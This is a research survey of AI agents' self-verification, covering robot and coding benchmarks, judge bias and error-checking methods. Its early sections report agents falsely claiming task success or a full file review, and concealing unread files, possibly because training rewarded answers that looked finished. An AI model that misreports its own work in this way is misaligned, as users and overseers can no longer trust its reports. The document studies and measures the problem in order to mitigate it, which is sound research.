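An agent that doesn't know its last action failed may misjudge whether it has completed the task. To test how much this matters, Chen and colleagues reran the ten models with two extra signals after each action. One indicated that the agent had tried to interact with something too far away, and the other that an obstacle had blocked its path. Neither revealed whether the goal was met. The table shows the change in each rate, in percentage points.

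| Model | W | B | False reports | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

The signals made nine of the ten models walk into obstacles less often, and most models made fewer attempts to reach things that were too far away. Gemini and Doubao completed many more tasks and reported nearly all of the additional completions correctly. Both models already reported well when they reached a goal, so their main problem was completing the task.

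InternVL's blocked moves fell from about 12 to 7 per episode, but it still left episodes without a report. GPT-5.4 still made false reports in about half of its episodes. Getting stuck therefore can't be the only cause of their reporting problems.

Claude Sonnet 4's results are harder to interpret. Its false reports fell by 23 points, while its correct reports of completed tasks barely rose. An increase in episodes that ended without a report accounts for only about a third of the drop. Some of the rest may be honest reports of failure, an improvement that B can't measure. If so, the model made many of its earlier false reports because it hadn't detected that an action had failed.

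### Agents with more evidence

VIGIL gives an agent unusually little information. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models that could gather much more. The benchmark has 25 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, such as hanging up a mug or stacking bowls. The model controls the robot by calling tools or writing short Python programs. It ends an attempt by calling "done" with a true-or-false claim of success, and a hidden program checks the outcome.

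Each model made three attempts at every task, or 75 per set-up. GPT-6 Astra, working through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, succeeded in 55 attempts. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 37 with the researchers' own control program and in 34 with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The table covers the failed attempts.

| Failed attempts | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, researchers' program | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
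|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Admitted failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Made no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Total | 20 | 38 | 41 |

Every attempt that ended without a claim had run out of tool calls or simulated time. Excluding these, Astra claimed success in 3 of 17 failures, and Opus did so in about half of its failures in both set-ups. The set-up affected how often Opus made a claim but hardly affected how reliable its claims were. The size of Astra's advantage is uncertain because it had only 20 failures. It also failed at fewer tasks than Opus, and those tasks may have been different in kind.

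Someone who reads only the agent's claim needs to know how often a claim of success is true. In these runs, Astra's claims of success were true 95% of the time (54 of 57), and Opus's were true 73% of the time in either set-up.

The agents in CodeActionBench could take pictures with cameras on the robot's head and each wrist, and retrieve earlier pictures. They could also read the position of each arm and the gap between the gripper's fingers, and check which fingers were touching something and whether a movement had reached its target. For example, a gripper that has closed completely isn't holding a mug, even if the mug looks close to it in the picture. An agent in VIGIL has to work all of this out from one image at a time.

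More evidence may partly explain why Astra made so few false claims. It can't be the whole explanation, because the two benchmarks also differ in their models, tasks and ways of reporting. In Lyu and colleagues' work, an agent's claim is simply true or false, so the agent can't lose credit for saying "open" when it should have said "success".

Other results for the same model make it even less likely that evidence is enough for judging success. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on 30 robot tasks, from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to inserting a graphics card. The agents had colour and depth cameras, readings of the robot's state and tools for locating objects. In simulation, Astra declared the task complete in 70.9% of the episodes it failed, and Opus 5.5 did so in 82.1% of its own.

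Astra's rate of false claims was 15% in one benchmark and 71% in the other. The benchmarks have different tasks, and RUIBench's simulated world keeps changing while the model thinks. In CodeActionBench, an agent uses the same command to claim success or admit failure, while RUIBench has a separate command for giving up. Having a separate command might make an agent less likely to admit failure, but neither study tested this. The rate of false claims depends on the set-up as well as the model.

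Bai and colleagues also provide evidence on the two readings of VIGIL's results. For 23 of the tasks, they gave a fresh judge only the final images that the agent had already received. The judge recognised 80.9% of Astra's false claims and 70.2% of Opus 5.5's as failures. For Astra, the judge was the same underlying model without the episode's history. Astra had made 92.1% of these claims without looking again, and Opus 5.5 had made 69.7% of its claims that way.

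This counts against poor visual perception as the main cause for these agents. The failure was usually visible in images they already had, and the model could detect it when that was its only task. The detection rate should be read with some caution, because a judge that rejected every claim would detect all the false ones. The result also doesn't establish that the agents claimed success as a default way to end the task. An agent may judge that it has finished because its program ran without an error. On a real robot, for instance, one of Claude Code's programs placed three dominoes without checking the spacing between them, and the agent then wrongly declared the task complete.

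Checking individual actions made little difference to how often failed episodes ended in a claim of completion. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after each grasp and placement, using only measurements available to the robot. When the results of these checks were reported, such claims fell from 14 to 13 of 16 failed episodes (87.5% to 81.2%). Both conditions had 60 episodes and a 73.3% success rate. Automatic retries lowered the share of failures claimed as complete to 75.0%, but only 2 of 32 retries corrected a failed grasp, and fewer tasks succeeded. A task can fail even when every grasp and placement succeeds, for example if the robot leaves dominoes too far apart to knock each other over.

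False claims also matter more when tasks are harder, because a larger share of claims then come from failed episodes. In simulation, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 succeeded in about 70% of episodes, and 74% of its claims of completion were true. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in only 39% of episodes, on a smaller set of tasks. If it reported every success there and claimed success in the same share of failed episodes as in simulation, only 44% of its claims would be true.

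### Judges that tend to agree

Models may falsely report success partly because they tend to approve of the records of actions they review. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this agreement bias. They had vision-language models judge about 1,300 attempts by agents at tasks on websites and desktop computers. The judges saw the task, the screenshots and the actions, but none of the agent's comments.

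The models approved most of the successful attempts and also many of the failed ones. The first number in each cell below is for a judge that simply assesses the attempt.

| Judge | Failures recognised | Successes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 90% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% |

The bias persisted when the judges reasoned step by step and across 28 versions of the scoring instructions. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts didn't help either, because a single verdict was right only 48% of the time on failed attempts at the website tasks.

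The bias also appeared when the judge and the agent were different models, so it differs from a model's leniency towards its own mistakes. Using another model as the judge isn't enough to remove it. Stronger judges did better, but GPT-5 still approved more than a fifth of the failures.

The second number in each cell is the result when the judge worked in two steps. It first described what a good attempt should look like, given only the task and the opening screenshot, and then judged the actual attempt against that description. For "buy the cheapest phone case", the description might include sorting by price, and a judge that has written this down is less likely to approve an agent that bought the first case it found.

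Every model tested recognised more failures this way, though most also rejected a few more successes. Some of those rejections are debatable. For example, an agent that buys the first result without comparing prices may happen to get the cheapest one, which the benchmark's scoring program accepts.

Andrade and colleagues also used a judge to supervise a simulated robot arm, which had to fit an L-shaped piece into a base and then hang a wrench on it. The judge could make the arm's controller replan its movements. The arm completed both parts in 24% of runs without a judge, 16% with the ordinary judge, and 32% with the two-step judge. The ordinary judge helped the arm complete one of the two parts more often, but apparently approved its work too readily after that. The percentages are consistent with 50 runs per condition, which would make each difference from the unsupervised arm only four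 runs.

Agreement bias could explain why Bai and colleagues' agents missed failures that a fresh judge detected. The agents had the whole history of their attempts in context, while the fresh judge had only the final images. If so, that is a reason to hide the history from the judge. But a study of text-based agents, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), suggests that hiding the agent's own words isn't enough. It examined 9,876 customer-service conversations in which agents handled flight changes, returns and phone problems. Judges were more likely to approve a conversation that contained phrases such as "successfully updated", whether or not the database had changed. Even when Advani removed the closing message, or all of the agent's text, no judge separated false successes from real ones well. The best score was 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

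The same study found that agents falsely claimed success much less often when someone else could check the result. In the airline and retail conversations, the agent did so in 45% and 47% of failures, respectively. In the telecom conversations, where a simulated customer could test whether the phone worked, it did so in 3% of failures. Telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so the customer's check may not account for the whole difference.

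### Training that rewards looking finished

A model may also make false claims because its training rewarded them. If a grader sees only a convincing final message, it gives the same reward whether the model finished the task or only appeared to. On easy tasks, the model does both, but as tasks get longer or harder, finishing takes more work while claiming to have finished still takes little.

The best evidence comes from agents that don't have to perceive a physical world. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, in which coding agents review a set of files and report on them. The files fit in the models' context, and the agents can open all of them. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs with 12 models, the agents left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs they claimed to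 have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% they didn't disclose that they had left files unread.

The agent's own context shows which files it opened, so neither poor vision nor a hidden state can explain these claims. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

Training may teach models to claim success falsely, but this is still a hypothesis. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, but they didn't test this themselves. They also describe how the problem could arise even if the graders made no mistakes. If a model always did the work it reported during training, it could have learnt either to finish tasks or to say that it had finished them. The difference would show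 only later, on tasks that take more effort to finish.

Neither explanation fits InternVL's behaviour in VIGIL, where it completed tasks but didn't report that it had. A model that had learnt to claim success would have reported those successes too.

OpenAI says it reduced o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still made a false claim or hid what they had left out in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Those reviews were possible to complete, so learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it stopped early.

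## Failure messages, coded checks and trained verifiers

An agent that often misjudges its own work needs a signal that it doesn't produce itself. The environment can return an error message when an action fails, a program can test each action before the agent takes it, or a second model, trained to recognise wrong actions, can choose among several proposals.

### Naming the unmet precondition

*RPMS* (2026) describes how a failure message that gives no reason, such as ALFWorld's "Nothing happens", can start a cycle. An agent with a wrong belief about the room tries an action that can't work, learns nothing from the message, and ends up with even less accurate beliefs. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) adds that a model without an explicit error report may invent a plausible but wrong cause. XENON's model did this when it couldn't get charcoal.

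Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *CAPE*, tested messages that name the cause. Suppose a one-armed robot is putting away groceries and tries to pick up the milk while it is still holding a box of cereal. CAPE handles this as follows:

1. A large language model writes the next step in ordinary words, "pick up the milk".
2. A smaller language model matches the step to the closest skill on the robot's list.
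3. A program compares the skill's preconditions with the current state and finds that the robot has no free hand.
4. The program puts this error into a new prompt, along with the task and the steps so far.
5. The large model proposes a corrective step, such as putting the cereal in the cupboard, and the program tests that step in the same way.

The large model never receives the list of skills or their preconditions. The error message reports that the hand isn't free, but the model has to infer from the earlier steps that the hand is holding cereal.

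Raman and colleagues varied the detail in the failure message. The shortest version was "Task Failed", a longer one named the action and the object, and the fullest named the unmet precondition. They also tried adding three examples of errors with their fixes. They used 100 household tasks in seven VirtualHome scenes, and six tasks in two rooms with Spot, a four-legged, one-armed Boston Dynamics robot. The planner was an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 generation.

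| Feedback | VirtualHome plans that run | VirtualHome errors resolved | VirtualHome plans rated correct | Spot plans rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | – | 38% | 17% |
| None, but tries the next-best actions | 76% | 4% | 39% | 13% |
| "Task Failed" | 98% | 26% | 41% | 18% |
| Names the failed action | 98% | 33% | 42% | 20% |
| Names the cause | 98% | 42% | 43% | 32% |
| Names the cause, with examples | 99% | 64% | 47% | 45% |

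An error counts as resolved if the plan gets past the failed step before another error occurs. Telling the model that a step had failed was enough to make almost every plan run. Naming the cause helped it fix the error in fewer attempts.

The ratings of correctness are weaker evidence. Five people judged each plan in the sample, and the VirtualHome percentages are consistent with 270 judgements of 54 plans. The difference between saying only "Task Failed" and naming the cause would then be four judgements. The Spot percentages are consistent with 60 judgements of 12 plans, so the rise from 18% to 32% would be eight judgements. CAPE's best version, which also changed how it matched steps to skills, reached 50% in both settings.

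The comparison with SayCan, an earlier planner, shows why ruling out impossible actions isn't enough. SayCan chooses each step from the robot's skills by combining the language model's score for each skill with an estimate of whether the robot can carry it out now. With perfect estimates in VirtualHome, all its plans ran, but raters judged only 29% of them correct. If the fridge is shut, such a filter removes "take the milk" without giving the model the reason. The model may then pick another possible action that doesn't help open the door.

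CAPE needs a program that has access to both the preconditions and the true state. It also assumes that a skill always works once its preconditions hold, so it has no message for failures such as a carton slipping out of the gripper.

### Recovering in stages

In *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025) had the language model diagnose failures without a hand-written list of preconditions. They used TEACh, a set of household tasks in AI2-THOR that the agent has to infer from a conversation between two people. The tasks take a person 117 actions on average, and an agent fails a task if more than 30 of its actions fail.

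GPT-4o writes a plan. When a step fails, the model answers up to three questions:

1. Does this step matter to the task? If it doesn't, as when a mug the agent is trying to clean is already clean, the agent skips it.
2. Is an earlier step missing? The model might add "pick up a knife" before "slice the bread", and the agent then tries the original step again.
3. Is there another way to get the same result, such as using a different knife?

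If the agent finishes the plan but the task is still incomplete, the model compares the task with the scene and writes any further steps needed.

In familiar rooms, this raised the success rate from 24.9% to 36.5%, which the paper reports as a gain of 11.5%. In unfamiliar rooms, the rate rose from 22.1% to 31.2%. Both versions started from the same plans. When GPT-4o received the same information but only a general request to reason about the failure, it succeeded in 30.9% of tasks in familiar rooms, so about half the gain didn't require the staged questions.

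The final review accounts for some of the rest. Without it, the staged method scored 32.0%, about the same as the general request. The review starts only when the task is still incomplete, and a household robot would have to judge that for itself. The false success reports in the previous section suggest that the robot would often skip a review it needed.

Removing the second question lowered the score to 32.0%, the same as removing the review, and removing both lowered it to 26.0%. The model proposed missing steps for 93% of the failures that reached the second question, but only 14% of the failed steps then succeeded. Farag and colleagues examined 30 that still failed. In 16, the agent couldn't find an object. In 10, the model had named the right preconditions but the action still failed, possibly because of where the agent was standing. The model had the preconditions wrong in only four.

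The same pattern holds across all failures. Missing objects caused 41% of them, poor positioning caused 32%, and holding the wrong object or nothing caused about 10%. A complete list of preconditions would help with that last group, but it wouldn't help the agent find a missing object such as the potato.

### Conditions that a program tests

A program can also test an action's conditions just before the agent acts and select a response if one is not met. *Open-Ended Instructable Embodied Agents with Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes HELPER, an agent that works this way on TEACh. GPT-4 turns the conversation into a short Python program. Before each step, HELPER checks hand-written conditions, such as holding a knife before slicing, and adjusts the plan if one is not met.

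Without these checks, success in unfamiliar rooms fell from 13.7% to 11.6%. Errors in perception reduced success much more. HELPER succeeded in 22.6% of tasks when the simulator gave it exact distances and object outlines, and in 30.2% when all its perception was perfect, although that last version also received exact failure reports and could make more failed attempts.

HELPER has to produce its own failure messages too. When an action fails, a vision-language model compares the camera image with a list of possible explanations, such as an object blocking the way, and passes the best match to GPT-4. Removing this step lowered the success rate to 12.9%, a much smaller drop than imperfect perception caused.

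Writing conditions by hand takes time and has to be repeated for new skills. *ConceptAgent* (Rivera, Byrd and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write them instead. The model receives a description of each action and a list of facts the agent can track, such as "is open" and "is holding an object". Its conditions for searching a container, for example, are that the container is visible, that it is open if it has a door, and that the robot's hand is empty. A program tests these conditions before the action. If any are unmet, it cancels the action and returns the unmet conditions to the planning model.

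The model wrote 38 conditions for ten actions, and 37 matched an expert's list of 42. It missed at least five of the expert's conditions and wrote one that was wrong. Its conditions were much better than the Minecraft recipes that Codex and Qwen recalled, probably because it only had to choose from a short list of relevant facts.

A program can apply such a list without error and still wrongly accept or reject an action. It checks the agent's list L against the perceived state ŝ, but the action works if the real preconditions P hold in the true state s. A mismatch between L and P, or between ŝ and s, can cause either error.

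| Fault | Result for the milk |
|---|---|
| L leaves out "hand empty" | False acceptance: the robot reaches for the milk while holding a cup |
| L adds "glass on the counter" | False rejection: the robot won't take the milk without a glass |
| ŝ wrongly includes "fridge open" | False acceptance: the gripper hits the door |
| ŝ wrongly leaves out "fridge open" | False rejection: the robot won't reach into an open fridge |

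Rivera and colleagues argue that a missing condition leaves the agent no worse off than having no check, since it would have tried the action anyway. An unnecessary condition can do more harm in code than in a prompt, because code blocks the action whenever that condition is unmet, while a language model sometimes ignores its own list of conditions and succeeds at the action.

In 40 simulated tasks, a ReAct agent running Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in two without the conditions and five with them. Adding a search in which the model itself scored possible sequences of actions raised the total to ten. Without the conditions, the search did not improve on the original two. These numbers are small, but they fit the earlier evidence that a model's own criticism helps more when an outside check accompanies it.

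An agent can respond badly even to an accurate failure message. In one run, the agent had to clear a dining table. Each time it tried to put something on the countertop, the program reported that the countertop wasn't visible. Adjusting its position solved the problem for the knife, salt, bread and pepper, but not for the lettuce. The model then treated the countertop as unreliable and put the lettuce on the floor, followed by the potato. The run counted as a success because the table was clear.

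Rivera and colleagues' trials with a real Spot robot show how much success depends on ŝ. The robot completed 6 of 30 tasks that involved moving an object. Its plans were accurate and it always reached its destinations, but it failed to locate the object in eight trials. It succeeded in 4 of 10 tasks in the tidiest scenes and 1 of 10 in the most cluttered.

### A language model testing given conditions

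In *Household Task Planning with Multi-Objects State and Relationship Using Large Language Models* (2025), Aoyama, Chakraborty and colleagues used a language model instead of a program to compare preconditions with object states. VirtualHome supplies the preconditions of each action and the exact state of the relevant objects. Before each step, GPT-4o takes both as input and outputs whether the preconditions hold. If it outputs "no", it also lists the unmet preconditions and generates a new step.

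Aoyama and colleagues tested this on two kinds of task: changing objects' states ("turn on all the lights") and moving objects ("put all the plums in the fridge"). The table shows success rates, first without the check and then with it, for the version that split the planning prompt into several messages.

| Model | Changing states (312 tasks) | Moving objects (103 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% → 89.4% | 79.6% → 81.6% |
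| GPT-4o mini | 69.6% → 75.0% | 43.7% → 40.8% |

For moving objects, these changes amount to two more successes with GPT-4o and three fewer with GPT-4o mini. The check mostly helped in the other tasks, where it stopped the agent from wasting steps on lights that were already on.

The check was less effective at preventing impossible actions. When GPT-4o had to move objects, 11.7% of tasks ended with an action that the simulator couldn't carry out, with or without the check. This is possibly because the method checks only the first version of a step. If GPT-4o rejects that version, the replacement goes to the simulator unchecked. A conventional program would be a better choice here, since it could compare the same preconditions with the same state exactly and test the replacement too.

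### Refused actions and silent failures

A check that runs before an action can prevent a failure that would otherwise produce no error message. Asaad Althoubi studied this in *Look Before You Leap* (September 2026), a different paper from the exploration study of the same name. Althoubi fixes the correct effect of each action in advance and sorts the results into three groups:

- **Success:** the action has the intended effect.
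- **Clean failure:** the checker refuses the action, or the action has no effect, and the agent finds out.
- **Silent failure:** the action changes the wrong thing and no error appears.

The experiments use computer commands and edits to program files, where a program can measure effects exactly. Whether an edit changed the right text depended heavily on how the agent specified the location. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone has added a line above them since it read the file, the edit overwrites the wrong lines. Across 224 Python files, shifting the text by one line made 99.1% of such edits fail silently. When the agent instead quoted the text to replace, and the program accepted only an exact and unique match, no edit went to the wrong place.

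Similarly, a kitchen robot that takes "the carton on the left of the top shelf" may bring juice after someone rearranges the fridge, but one that must first find a label reading "milk" will stop if it can't see one.

Exact matching is safe but rejects many edits that would have been fine. When the files had changed slightly, it applied only 18% of edits correctly. A looser rule that accepted similar text applied 98% correctly and put the other 2% in the wrong place. Althoubi's method accepts a similar passage only if it is a close match and clearly better than the next-best one. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but applied only 51% of the single edits that the looser rule was tested on.

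Althoubi's command checker checks whether a command is well formed, whether the program it calls exists, and whether that program accepts the options given. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly refused 10.0% of valid ones. The first two checks caught half of the invalid commands and never refused a valid one. All the wrong refusals came from the third check, which uses a list of options taken from each program's help text and treats any real option missing from that text as an error. When the checker stopped ruling on one ambiguous type of option, wrong refusals fell to 7.0% and it missed no additional errors, but the evaluation contained no errors of that type.

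Those rates look less favourable when most commands are valid. In the test, 80% of commands were invalid. If only 5% were, the checker would stop about 48 of the 50 invalid commands in every 1,000, but also 67 of the 950 valid ones, so most of its refusals would be wrong. Althoubi recommends letting only the two exact tests block a command and having the option test issue a warning instead. If a requirement is unnecessary, the agent can then go ahead and find that out.

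The invalid commands were artificial, and a real model's mistakes may be different. Althoubi checked only 42 commands and nine edits from a real model, all of them valid. The method also tests only whether an action can work as written, so it accepts a valid command that deletes the wrong file.

### Training a verifier on invented mistakes

An action can meet all its preconditions and still be wrong for the task, as when an agent told to fetch a ball picks up a sponge. Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, trained a verifier to catch both this kind of mistake and unmet preconditions. In their method, VeGAS, the agent's model proposes 16 actions at each step, with reasoning for each. The verifier judges every proposal five times, writing out its reasoning before answering "yes" or "no". The agent takes the action with the largest share of "yes" verdicts.

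The agent and the verifier both start from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model. Singhi and colleagues trained the agent on successful demonstrations. A verifier also needs examples of mistakes, so they had OpenAI's o3 rewrite about 11,000 successful attempts to include plausible errors, such as using the wrong object, putting something in the wrong place or violating a precondition. In one example, o3 changes the correct next action from finding a tennis racket to picking it up, then explains that the agent hasn't located the racket yet and marks the action as wrong. They trained the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong actions.

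VeGAS was tested on LangR, a set of household tasks in the Habitat simulator, and on EB-ALFRED, a version of the ALFRED tasks. Both include types of instructions that the agent wasn't trained on.

| Success rate | LangR | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 65% | 44% |
| With an untrained verifier | 64% | 44% |
| With the trained verifier | 71% | 49% |

The untrained verifier gave no improvement, even though it chose from the same 16 proposals. This matches the self-critique results for older and smaller models, and Singhi and colleagues found the same with Gemma-3-4B. The trained verifier also helped larger models that had no training on these tasks, raising Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 30% to 38% on EB-ALFRED and InternVL3.5-38B from 24% to 35%.

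Some of the extra success could come from using more computation on each step. To test this, Singhi and colleagues compared VeGAS with self-consistency, which takes the most common of many proposed actions. With the same number of model calls, VeGAS improved more. They ran this comparison only on EB-ALFRED, not on Habitat.

The gains were uneven. Success rose from 22% to 34% on EB-ALFRED's longest tasks but fell from 48% to 41% on tasks that describe an object by its appearance. With 50 tasks in each group, neither change is conclusive, but the fall would make sense if the verifier made little use of the image. A version trained without images did just as well on LangR, at 71%, and nearly as well on EB-ALFRED, at 47.5%.

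Singhi and colleagues suggest that the text-only verifier gets enough information from the agent's reasoning, which describes the scene. In that case, the verifier has no independent view of the room. If the agent writes that the fridge is open when it is shut, the verifier may judge the next action as if the fridge were open. The verifier has learned from training which actions tend to be wrong, but unlike an error message or a sensor reading, it adds no new evidence about the current state.

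### Cost, coverage and mistakes that can't be undone

Coded checks need the least computation. Althoubi's command checker typically takes less than three milliseconds once it has loaded a program's options, and it needs no language model. CAPE makes about one to two extra model requests per plan. VeGAS makes 96 model calls for each action instead of one, or 1,920 for a task with 20 actions. Because the calls can run in parallel, an action takes only about eight seconds instead of three, but the total computation is no smaller.

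*SAGE* (2026) also combines checks and messages. It uses about 250 lines of rules to test household plans before the agent acts. When something fails, the language model rewrites only the rest of the current subgoal. In tests with deliberately introduced failures, SAGE and methods that rewrote the whole plan both recovered every time, but the other methods needed 2.4 to 3.3 times as many model calls.

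The methods differ in how much preparation they need. HELPER's conditions took expert work, and VeGAS needed thousands of demonstrations as well as o3 to generate examples of mistakes. CAPE's messages take almost no work in a simulator that already reports errors, but on a real robot someone has to supply the preconditions and a way to check whether they hold.

A trained verifier covers more kinds of mistake than error messages or coded checks. In one LangR task, the agent had to put a sports object on a table and proposed picking up a sponge. The agent could pick up the sponge, so neither an error message nor a precondition check would have stopped it, but VeGAS's verifier recognised that a sponge isn't a sports object. Coded checks accept any error that their conditions don't express, a limit that Afoud and Wu (2026) describe in *VReAct*. They can still make most of the corrections when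 the common errors are simple, as in Afoud and Wu's small pilot with a question-answering agent, where they made eight of the nine.

The trained verifier has wider coverage, but it can accept a wrong action or reject a right one, whereas the sound verifiers in the Blocksworld experiments never accepted a wrong plan. It can also choose only from the proposals it receives. Using o3 as the judge, Singhi and colleagues estimated that a set of ten proposals contained at least one correct action 89% of the time. In the remaining cases, even a perfect verifier would have no correct action to choose.

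VeGAS acts on the highest-scoring proposal even if the verifier has rejected all of them. Requiring a minimum score would let the agent stop and look again, but it might also make the agent refuse some good actions.

That option matters most when the agent can't undo a mistake, because it then has to check before acting. An agent can safely learn from an error message when the environment refuses the action, as VirtualHome does when an agent tries to take something from a closed fridge. In a real kitchen, the message may arrive after a glass dish has cracked in the oven. Restoring an earlier state isn't always possible, and Althoubi points out that a system that does so only after an error will never respond to a silent failure.
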